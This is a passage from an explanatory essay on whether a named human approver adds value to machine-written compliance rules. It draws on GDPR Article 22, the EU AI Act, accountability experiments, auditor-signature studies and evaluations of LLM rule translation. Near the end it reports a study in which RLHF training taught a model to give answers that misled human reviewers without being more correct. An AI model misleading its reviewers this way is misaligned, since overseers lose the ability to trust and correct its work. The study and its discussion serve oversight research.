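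In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, which made it harder to use the evasion Green described, adding a person who approves everything. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as trade secrets. It argued that lenders made the decisions and that it only supplied information.

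The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise nobody would have to give the applicant the protection of Article 22. The lender, which couldn't explain the score, could claim that its staff had made the decision. The agency could explain the score but would claim that it hadn't made a decision. The court didn't specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score, so the ruling may not apply to a bank whose staff often depart from it.

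Signing a rule in advance does little to satisfy Article 22. Suppose a lawyer has signed a European hospital's rule that only a patient's designated doctor may read the patient's record, and software automatically suspends anyone who breaks it. If the software suspends a doctor who was covering a colleague's night shift, nobody has considered that doctor's case, so the suspension may well be solely automated. If the software instead only alerts a supervisor, who investigates and can decide to do nothing, Article 22 probably doesn't apply, even if no one signed the rule.

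### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU but has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. They make it easier to automate significant decisions, with tighter conditions for sensitive data such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the regulator describing the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

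The new law also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 report on recruitment, the involvement must be active and not a "rubber stamp". The ICO had taken this position for years before Parliament put the word "meaningful" into the law.

*What are the ADM safeguards?*, part of the draft guidance that the ICO published in March, distinguishes involvement from intervention. Involvement happens while someone is making the decision, and helps determine whether the rules on automated decisions apply. Intervention happens afterwards, when a person asks for a human to review a decision that software has made. Approving a rule months earlier is neither of these, because it happens before anyone has applied to the company.

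The ICO went further in October 2026, when it asked for evidence about AI agents. An agent may take many small steps that together have a large effect on someone, and Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects organisations to assess the whole sequence. Human input at one point won't necessarily be enough. For example, an agent might read 400 job applications, rank them and reject all but ten, leaving a manager to interview those ten. The manager helps choose the successful candidate but has no part in rejecting the other 390.

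The ICO recommends that reviewers have the authority to change the outcome, understand the system's logic and limitations, and weigh the factors it relied on. Critics of careless sign-off want much the same conditions. The ICO also suggests registering every agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. The owner is the closest equivalent to a named approver in the ICO's proposals, but would be responsible for an agent and not for each rule it follows.

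Some of this may change. The ICO consulted on a draft of the guidance on automated decisions, and Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, expects the regulator to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027.

### Overseers and signatories under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight and a signature as separate duties. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and employee monitoring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

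Overseers therefore need the power to intervene, but they don't generally have to approve an output before it takes effect. Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, is an exception. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exemptions for some police and border work. Even then, the reviewers confirm individual matches, not the rule that produced them.

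Article 47 requires the signature. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must draw up a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements, keep the declaration up to date, and hold it for the authorities for ten years. The declaration must give the signatory's name and position and identify the organisation they signed for. By issuing it, the provider takes responsibility for the system's compliance. One signature may therefore cover a system with thousands of rules, and the signatory doesn't have to be one of the people who will oversee the system.

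These duties haven't started, although many guides still give August 2026 as the date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act may also treat a rule differently depending on who wrote it. Its introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules "defined solely by natural persons", so a hospital rule that a lawyer wrote by hand is probably outside the Act. If a language model drafted the rule and the lawyer approved it, it is less clear whether the exclusion applies, because she adopted the rule but didn't define it alone.

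### Which laws support a signature on each rule

| Law | What people must do | Does it support a signature on each rule? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer must report on time | No. The duty applies with or without one |
| US Appointments Clause | A properly appointed officer must issue or ratify a regulation | Yes for public regulations, but the signature may come later |
| *Pintarich* majority | An official must reach a conclusion | Unclear. A signature alone doesn't prove that one did |
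| Germany's section 35a | A lawmaker must permit automation where no discretion exists | No. It requires legal permission |
| GDPR Article 22 | Someone must genuinely decide the case, unless an exception applies | No. It concerns each person's case |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Someone must be meaningfully involved, or the safeguards apply | No. It concerns each person's case |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 47 | Trained people must oversee each high-risk system, and someone must sign for it | No. The signature covers the whole system |

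The SB 53 rule would be just as lawful without Ortega's signature, so a company that requires it should do so because it expects better rules or better evidence. Where software makes decisions about people, requiring a signature on every rule could even reduce human review of individual cases, which is where European and UK law are most likely to require a person. If the company's only lawyer spends her week approving rules, she may have no time to look at the case of the doctor on the night shift.

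## Does signing by name make people more careful?

Since the law rarely requires a signature on each rule, a company has to decide whether Maria Ortega's signature is worth her time. Fuller's cautionary function suggests that she will read the 15-day rule more closely if her name is going on it. Psychologists have tested a similar idea on people who work with imperfect automation, and accounting researchers have studied what happened when countries began naming individual auditors. The results are mixed, and none of the studies involved machine-written rules.

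### Experiments on accountability

People can rely heavily on an automated aid even when they know it makes mistakes. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a target and watched gauges in a simulated cockpit. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

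| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved performance overall, but students who had it missed far more of the events it didn't announce. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Overrating the aid doesn't explain this, because they guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. Telling Ortega that language models make mistakes may therefore do little to stop her from accepting a particular mistake.

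Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students who were not accountable. A smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had a similar result. Fifty-two students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but not if the experimenters held them accountable.

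Unlike the students, professional pilots did not perform significantly differently when researchers held them accountable. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), the pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Those who said they felt accountable, whether or not the researchers had held them accountable, did better. But the researchers found this only when they looked back through the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Perhaps answering to an experimenter adds little for pilots who are already responsible for passengers' lives. A general counsel, who already has professional duties and a reputation to protect, may be more like the pilots than the students.

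Accountability can also change what people try to achieve. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large body of research and concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only under fairly narrow conditions. People need to know that they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion. Their audience should be well informed, care about accuracy and how people reached the decision, and have a legitimate reason to ask. It also helps if people don't know the audience's view, because they tend to move towards it when they do. People who have already committed themselves to a decision tend to look for ways to defend it.

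A release process could easily get all of this wrong. Suppose an engineer sends Ortega a finished rule on Friday afternoon and tells her that the chief executive wants it live by Monday. She knows what her audience wants to hear, and she has already seen one answer in the draft. If she later has to explain her approval, she may concentrate on justifying it. The company would do better to tell her at the start that an outside lawyer, whose opinion she doesn't know, will ask how she chose between the possible readings of "discovering".

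*Do the Right Thing* tested professionals from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability didn't always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could encourage them to emphasise what the people they answered to would accept. Hall (2015) lists other harmful effects that researchers have linked to accountability, including wasted resources, more age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations.

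The effect of signing also depends on what the signer has to answer for. An approver who answers only for outcomes may worry about missed deadlines, while one who answers for the process has to show what she read and asked. Experiments have tended to favour accountability for the process, though *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* points out that this research has blind spots. One danger for a company is that people learn to produce a good-looking file. Ortega could record every question she was supposed to ask without caring about the answers.

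### When countries began to name auditors

Laboratory experiments last an hour or two, and the participants rarely have much to lose. Auditing provides evidence from professionals doing their real jobs. An outside firm gives an opinion on a public company's accounts, and one person at the firm, the *engagement partner*, leads the audit. In some countries, investors used to see only the firm's name. When a country starts to require the partner's name as well, researchers can check whether audits improve.

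The UK made engagement partners sign the audit report for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared the first year under the requirement with earlier audits. Abnormal accruals fell significantly. Accruals are accounting entries for income or costs that don't coincide with cash payments, and unusually large ones can be a sign that managers are manipulating profits. Companies were also less likely to narrowly reach an earnings threshold. Auditors were more likely to object to something in the accounts (a qualified opinion), and audit fees rose.

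The results generally held when Carcello and Li compared British companies with similar ones in the US and elsewhere in Europe. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (Liu, 2017) also found that British financial analysts had better information after the change, partly because audits had improved. But the requirement came just after the 2008 banking crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. Comparing countries removes this problem only if the crisis affected their auditors similarly.

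Dutch audit partners also had to start signing, but without the same apparent benefit. Blay and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, used several measures of audit quality to compare the Netherlands with the UK, which had not yet introduced its own requirement, and detected no substantial change.

The US chose a weaker requirement. In 2009, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates US auditors, suggested that partners sign audit reports in their own names. It thought "the act of signing itself" would make them feel more accountable, as chief executives were supposed to feel when they certified company accounts. Accounting firms replied that partners were already accountable and that a signature would expose them to lawsuits. After years of argument, the PCAOB settled for having audit firms name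 the partner on a separate document, Form AP. This has applied since 31 January 2017, and firms can file the form up to 35 days after the audit report appears in a company's filing. The partner still signs only the firm's name on the report.

*Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found better audits, higher fees and shorter delays in the rule's first year. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li, Stein and colleagues, 2019) also found some improvements when it compared companies before and after the rule. But a comparison over time can't separate the rule's effect from the effects of other changes that year.

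They therefore added two control groups. The first contained large companies that had already identified their audit partner at a shareholder meeting and put the recording or transcript online. The second contained companies whose auditors had reported shortly before the rule began. If naming makes partners more careful, audits should have improved more at companies where the rule made the partner's name public for the first time than in either control group.

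Eight of nine measures of quality did not differ significantly. The exception was that companies with newly named partners became quicker to recognise bad news in their accounts, relative to good news. That might be a real benefit, but one significant result in nine could also be due to chance.

The rule could have had an effect even though the result wasn't significant, so Cunningham and colleagues also calculated how large that effect could have been. Compared with companies that had already named their partners, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on abnormal accruals ran from −0.019 to 0.014, where a negative number means better audits. The standard deviation of abnormal accruals, which describes how much companies typically differ, was 0.086.

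```
largest likely improvement:   0.019 / 0.086 ≈ 0.22 standard deviations
largest likely deterioration: 0.014 / 0.086 ≈ 0.16 standard deviations
```

For every measure without a significant difference, the effect was probably no larger than a third of a standard deviation. Assuming a normal distribution, an improvement of that size would move a company in the middle of a ranking of 100 up about 13 places. A large immediate effect therefore seems unlikely, but a modest one remains possible. The study covers only the first year, and companies often take more than two years to reveal mistakes in their accounts, so the researchers had to use statistical predictors of misstatements instead of counting actual misstatements.

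Fees rose by about 4% relative to companies that had already named their partners, but not significantly relative to the other control group. Accounting firms had predicted that partners who feared blame would order unnecessary work and hesitate to use their judgement. Higher fees without a clear improvement in quality fit that prediction, although the extra work could have had benefits that the measures missed.

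### Why the audit studies disagree

British partners sign the report itself, whereas American partners' names appear only on a form filed later. This is the most obvious explanation, since the American rule would lose any psychological effect of writing one's name under an opinion. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Dutch partners also sign and their audits didn't noticeably improve.

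Another possibility is that American partners had less room to improve. The PCAOB already inspected their work and could punish them personally, and investors could bring class actions, which Cunningham and colleagues note were not available in the UK. If so, a signature should make the most difference to people who otherwise have little reason to worry about being wrong, which would also explain why accountability helped students but not pilots.

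Publicity may also matter, because a partner has little reason to fear for her reputation if investors ignore her name. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that early studies found no significant market reaction when the PCAOB published the forms.

Ortega's approval has something in common with each arrangement. Like a British partner, she signs what she is responsible for, before it takes effect. But her name appears only in an internal record, which the public never sees and people inside the company may not look at until something goes wrong. If the company wants the signature to affect her behaviour, it should probably have someone ask her about a few of her approvals each quarter.

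She may also become careful in the wrong way, as the accounting firms feared their partners would. Starting the 15 days at the first alert protects her from missing a deadline, but California's officials would have to read the false alarms. When she explains why she chose the early date, she should therefore include the extra work it will create for other people.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley makes executives certify

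The PCAOB's comparison with chief executives referred to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 302, a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's financial condition. Another section makes it a crime to knowingly make a false certification.

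Letting executives certify "to their knowledge" could reward those who avoid finding things out, so Section 302 also makes executives responsible for the company's internal controls. They must certify that they have designed these controls so that important information reaches them, have recently evaluated the controls, and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

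Some executives collect signed statements, called *sub-certifications*, from their subordinates. The head of a division might get these statements from her own managers, then sign one saying that the division's revenue figures are complete and that she knows of no unreported fraud. But this chain can become a way to pass blame down. A manager who receives the same one-page form every quarter may sign it as casually as she thinks her boss does.

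Sarbanes-Oxley's effect on executives' care is hard to measure because so much changed at once. The Act also created the PCAOB and tightened the rules for auditors, and the scandals must have frightened many executives. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that companies manipulated profits less through accounting entries after the Act passed, reversing a long rise. But they increasingly managed profits through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These decisions can harm a company without making its accounts false.

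The same could happen with compliance rules. If editing a rule requires Ortega's signature but changing the alert threshold doesn't, an engineer who wants fewer reports can easily change the threshold instead. The company might end up with more careful rules and still report fewer incidents than it should.

Researchers also disagreed about how investors responded. Shortly before Congress passed the Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, ordered the top executives of 947 large companies to swear to their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found little reaction in share prices, while Hirtle (2006) found gains at bank holding companies whose executives certified. The statements may have been worth more at banks because outsiders find banks' accounts hard to judge. Share prices reflect only what investors believed, and an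 executive could impress investors without having checked anything.

One prosecution showed the limits of rules that depend on what executives know. Richard Scrushy, founder of the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges under the certification rules. Several of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud. Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him.

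### The retracted study on signing first

For several years, many people thought organisations could make signatures more effective just by moving them. In 2012, Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people were more honest when they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. The idea was that signing first would make people think about honesty when they were tempted to lie. Two of their three experiments took place in a laboratory. In the third, customers of a car insurance company reported how far they had driven, and those who signed first apparently admitted to driving about 10% further.

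The finding appealed to governments and companies because changing a form costs almost nothing. In 2020, however, the same five researchers and two colleagues published experiments that failed to reproduce it, including a direct replication, with more than 1,200 participants, of one of the laboratory studies. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had very different mileages before the experiment, which shouldn't have happened if the company had assigned them at random.

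In 2021, the blog Data Colada showed that the insurance data were almost certainly fabricated. In the data, customers were equally likely to have driven any distance up to 50,000 miles, and nobody had driven further. Real drivers cluster around typical distances, and a few drive much more. The journal retracted the paper that September.

Designers of approval screens therefore have no good reason to expect more honesty from putting the signature box first. But the insurance study's retraction doesn't count against signatures in general, because every customer signed somewhere and the study never compared signing with not signing. The research on accountability still provides a reasonable case for telling Ortega early that she will have to justify her decision, regardless of where she signs.

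### Ten thousand signatures a month

An affidavit is a written statement that someone swears is true, and lying in one can be a crime. In many American states, a lender seeking a court's permission to repossess a home has to provide an affidavit from someone who knows what the borrower owes. In 2010, it emerged that mortgage companies had been producing these affidavits in bulk, a practice known as *robo-signing*. An employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without checking their figures. If he had spent 160 hours a month doing nothing else, he would have had less than a minute for each.

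GMAC and other lenders suspended many foreclosures. In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses.

The affidavits had almost everything that advocates of a named approver ask for. They named a person, made specific claims and carried legal penalties. But the signer lacked both the time to check the claims and an employer that wanted him to. Many of the borrowers were behind on their payments, so an affidavit could be right about the debt and still be false, because the signer had sworn to knowledge he didn't have. Similarly, a company that looks only at whether its approved rules turn out to be correct would miss approvers who sign without checking.

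### Lawyers who sign invented citations

Overwork is less of an excuse for lawyers who file documents citing court cases that a language model invented. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing promises that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the filing is supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Judges can punish lawyers who break the rule.

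In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against an airline, and it supplied court decisions that didn't exist. He trusted the results, but he wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague signed the filing. The colleague trusted his research and didn't read the cases. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. A general counsel who signs a rule because the engineers have tested it could make the same mistake.

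The threat of sanctions doesn't prevent every invented citation, even at large firms. The filing that Futurium treated as proof that human review can't work came from Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious law firms in the United States.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that cite cases invented by AI, which listed several hundred decisions by the end of 2025. That count doesn't measure how often lawyers fail to check their citations. Many entries involve people who represented themselves, and the database omits inventions that nobody noticed. It also doesn't record how many lawyers used a language model and checked its work properly. If 500 lawyers each submitted a filing with invented cases, the failure rate would be 5% out of 10,000 filings prepared with AI, but 0.05% out of a million. The count may also rise because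 more lawyers use AI or because judges have learned to look for invented cases, even if each lawyer is as careful as before.

Even an accurate failure rate wouldn't show how much the signature contributes, because there are no similar lawyers to compare against who don't have to sign. Courts require all of them to. The threat of sanctions may prevent thousands of invented citations a year, but no database would record them, because the lawyers would have looked up the cases and deleted the citations before filing.

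Invented citations are also unusually easy to catch. The opposing lawyer has a reason to look up every case, and a search that finds nothing usually means the case doesn't exist. No one inside Ortega's company has the same incentive to challenge her rule, and she can't use a database to check whether "discovering" means the first alert. If she approves a bad reading, the rule could run for years before anyone has a reason to question it.

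## Can reviewers find the mistakes in machine-written rules?

To measure how many mistakes Maria Ortega would catch, a researcher first has to decide which of the rules she reviews are wrong. Anyone would call an invented court case a mistake, but lawyers can disagree in good faith about how to read "discovering" until a court settles the matter.

### When trained people write different rules

In *Encoding legislation* (2023), Witt, Huggins and colleagues had three legally trained research assistants turn parts of Australia's Copyright Act into code, working for up to 7.5 hours a week. In the first week, the assistants worked alone on four exceptions that let people use copyrighted works for purposes such as research, criticism or satire. At the start of the second week, they met for two hours to agree on key terms, then worked alone on three other sections.

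The researchers compared the results as submitted, and again after tidying up names, tenses and rules that wouldn't run.

| Average similarity between coders | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Some of the disagreement was superficial, because the comparison was based on matching text and a coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two rules that always give the same result. Three people are also too few to show how much coders usually disagree. Because the sections changed between weeks, the meeting may not have caused all of the improvement.

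Other differences affected the law's meaning. The Act lists matters to which "regard shall be had" when deciding whether a use for research or study is fair. Two coders wrote these as obligations, but the third wrote them as ordinary facts. One coder also merged "research or study" into a single term, although an Australian court had considered the two separately. A reader of only the code and the statute would have had little reason to object.

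Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) note in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that people long treated turning law into code as literal translation, an approach researchers have recently questioned. Witt and colleagues regard any coded rule as one interpretation of the law, which only a court can confirm. Australian courts can't give an opinion on that interpretation in advance because they need a real dispute to decide.

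A tracker that allowed 50 days for an SB 53 report would be plainly wrong, but a competent lawyer could defend one that starts the 15 days when the incident is confirmed. Studies that compare machine-written rules with a single expert's version can count that defensible reading as an error, and they miss any mistake the expert also made.

### Comparing rules by what they decide

It is fairer to compare two versions of a rule by whether they give the same answers. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of yes-or-no conditions. Another model matched the conditions that meant the same thing in different trees. A solver then found the combinations of facts for which two trees gave different answers, and a language model rewrote selected combinations as short stories for a lawyer to judge.

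Trees that looked alike still gave different answers in many cases. The models' answers were evenly split on whether the EU AI Act bans a system that sorts people by race for the police, a question on which legal commentators are also divided. For SB 53, the method might produce a story in which an alert fires on 1 March, the team confirms the incident on 12 March, and the company reports it on 20 March. The question would then be whether the report was late.

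The method could also miss that question. The solver compares two trees only down to the level where they share conditions. If both trees contain "reported within 15 days of discovery" but define "discovery" differently at a lower level, the solver treats them as identical. Vernie and Grabmair could test whether their matching was consistent, but not whether it was correct.

### Mistakes that don't show in the code

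Some mistakes are easy to find because the program stops working. In Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), researchers at Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to turn Georgia's rules for SNAP, the US food assistance scheme, into a program that determines whether an applicant must register for work. Given a short instruction, the model wrote code that used the applicant's school status without collecting it, so the program crashed, which a reviewer could notice without knowing benefits law.

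The researchers also had the model work in stages, first summarising the policy, then outlining the program, then writing it. The summary said that people aged 51 to 59 had to register but left out the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or care for a young child. The outline instead exempted every caretaker, regardless of whom they cared for. The final program didn't run, but if it had, it would have looked finished despite those faults. A detailed one-step instruction worked best, though its output was only partly correct.

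A reviewer who reads only the code can't tell that an exemption is missing. Omissions were common when GPT-4o summarised official policy documents on SNAP and Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme. Its summaries averaged above 4 out of 5 for accuracy in every state, but no higher than 3.2 for completeness in any state. The two people who scored them weren't experts in the states' policies, so they may have missed some omissions.

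Giving the model the right source prevented many errors. The researchers asked it to fill in a form with the SNAP rules of three states. From memory, it got every income and asset limit wrong, but with the policy text it got nearly every value right. In one of the exceptions, the relevant passage was missing from the document collection, and the model gave a wrong value anyway.

Code can also run smoothly and still be wrong. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four statements that a language model translated into code. Three of the translations looked correct but were wrong. One, about a satellite and the International Space Station, measured distance along the Earth's surface, so a satellite 400 kilometres up would be at zero distance from the ground directly below it. Another contained a check that came out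 true without testing anything. Only test cases chosen to separate right answers from wrong ones exposed these errors. Four statements are too few to establish an error rate, and the model dates from January 2024.

*Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) reports better results. GPT-4o turned 13 US state laws on data breaches into Python, and nearly all of the code compiled. The model also recorded most features of the statutes accurately, including in laws that were new to it. These scores mainly measure how well the code preserved the text and structure of each law. They are weaker evidence of whether a program built on that code would reach the right answer about a particular breach.

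Nested exceptions still cause errors in newer models. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), leading models correctly applied the English-language requirement for UK immigration in all 43 scenarios but failed when exceptions had exceptions of their own. The researchers work for a company that sells a competing rule engine, so an independent test would be more convincing. Even specialised systems from 2026 make mistakes, and experts objected to about 6% of the rules that SAGE's judge approved.

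People overlook provisions too. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) compared an AI search tool called STARA with the US Department of Labor's own survey of unemployment law in the 50 states. At first, STARA seemed to be right 83% of the time. The researchers then checked its apparent false positives against the statutes and found that many were real provisions the department had left out, which raised the figure to 92%. Reviewers looking for omissions should therefore probably use a machine to search, even if a machine also wrote the rule.

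### People checking machines

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether Ortega would improve on the software. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

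When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse by an average of 0.54. Perhaps people who know a subject well also know when to overrule the machine. Ortega might therefore improve the choice of start date but do harm by overruling a program that checks whether every exception appears in the code. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference.

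Most of these experiments tested decisions about single cases, and they date from 2020 to mid-2023, before language models were in wide use. Later experiments suggest that fluent output makes checking harder. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave doctors advice from ChatGPT on six cases. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%, while those whose advice contained none scored 85%. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI.

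Training a model to please its reviewers can make its mistakes harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers, before and after a common form of training that rewards answers people approve of. The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. Reviewers became 24 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer on reading questions, and 18 points more likely on programming. Some faulty programs passed every test the reviewers wrote. A company that trains its rule-writing model on whatever its lawyers approve could get the same result.

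Software can also help people review. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code written by ChatGPT. The model caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. Contractors who used it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. OpenAI was evaluating its own tool, and it is easier to settle whether a program has a bug than whether it implements a statute correctly. Still, a lawyer with limited time could realistically weed out false alarms.

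### Does an automated judge use the rule?

A company might also ask a language model whether particular cases comply with a rule, and treat sensible verdicts as evidence that the rule works. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether such verdicts depend on the rule at all. They gave five models up to 200 cases in each of 20 areas, including data protection, finance and AI safety. They then changed the rule but not the case, and counted how often the verdict changed.

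| Change to the rule | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Deleted | 5.3% |
| "Must" turned into "must not" | 7.0% |
| Replaced with a rule from another area | 8.2% |

When given the proper rule, the four general-purpose models were right 90% to 92% of the time. Deleting the rule changed their accuracy by less than four percentage points. The fifth model, a safety filter that the researchers had adapted to a task it wasn't built for, did barely better than chance.

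Many of the cases may have been easy. A model given a case about a hospital selling patient records without consent can reach the right verdict without being given the law. To check this, Sadhu and colleagues looked at cases that a model got right with the rule and wrong without it. In these, substituting an unrelated rule changed between 73% and 100% of the verdicts, which they take as a sign that models follow the rule closely when it matters. Their selection of cases explains at least part of this result, because the model got these cases wrong without the rule, and an unrelated rule provides about as little help as no rule. There were also few such cases, at most 187 out of nearly 4,000 for any model.

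All the models were open, with at most 70 billion parameters, and the best current systems may behave differently. The standard prompt also cut off each rule after 300 characters, so it may have left out the relevant clause. But when the researchers supplied the full rule and told the models to quote the relevant clause first, none became significantly more accurate and one became less accurate.

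A judge that relies on prior knowledge is least useful where the law is surprising or has recently changed. If California shortened the SB 53 deadline to ten days, such a judge might keep approving reports filed on day 14. A company can run the deletion test on its own judge before relying on it. If the verdicts stay the same without the rule, Ortega can learn very little from them about whether the rule is right.

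### Three cases about individual decisions

The best-known failures of human review involve decisions about individual people. These failures are weaker evidence about approving rules, but they show how working conditions can affect reviewers.

In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna considered appropriate for it, and doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and happened after patients had received their care. Even so, the doctors could hardly have corrected a mistake in the list by signing the resulting rejections, and having one doctor question the list itself might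 have helped more patients.

Reviewers with enough time may still lack the freedom to disagree. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need in rehabilitation. In November 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the estimate, and that employees who strayed from it risked losing their jobs. For an estimate of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. UnitedHealth said that the tool was only a guide and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria. If STAT's account is right, employees had information about their patients that was missing from the algorithm's data, and a strong reason not to act on it.

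Michigan provides a rare comparison of automated decisions made with and without human involvement. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state used a system called MiDAS to accuse thousands of residents of fraudulently claiming unemployment benefits. The state later reviewed the accusations.

| How the state reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
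| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rate was about half as high when people were involved, but those cases may have had stronger evidence. "Some human involvement" could also mean very little. A 44% error rate is still far too high for accusations of fraud.

One of the reported faults in MiDAS was in a rule that spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The software would treat her as still earning $500 a week and hiding it. An official who looked carefully at her file might have cleared her, but testing the rule on her example before activation could have protected everyone in her position. In Australia's robodebt scheme, which Witt and colleagues use as a warning, legal errors in the code led to hundreds of thousands of false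 welfare debts and a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

### What a reviewer needs

Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which lawyers review machine-written legal rules containing known mistakes under different conditions. The evidence for each condition comes from related research, and some of it is limited.

Ortega needs to see the source text beside the whole rule. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), a study of rules about how programmers organise software, a second reviewer rejected six of 40 rules that the first had approved. Five of those disagreements came from two fields that the review sheet didn't show. The fields were left out by accident, so this wasn't a planned comparison of review sheets. To find omissions, it probably also helps to list the statute's duties and exceptions and look for each one in the rule.

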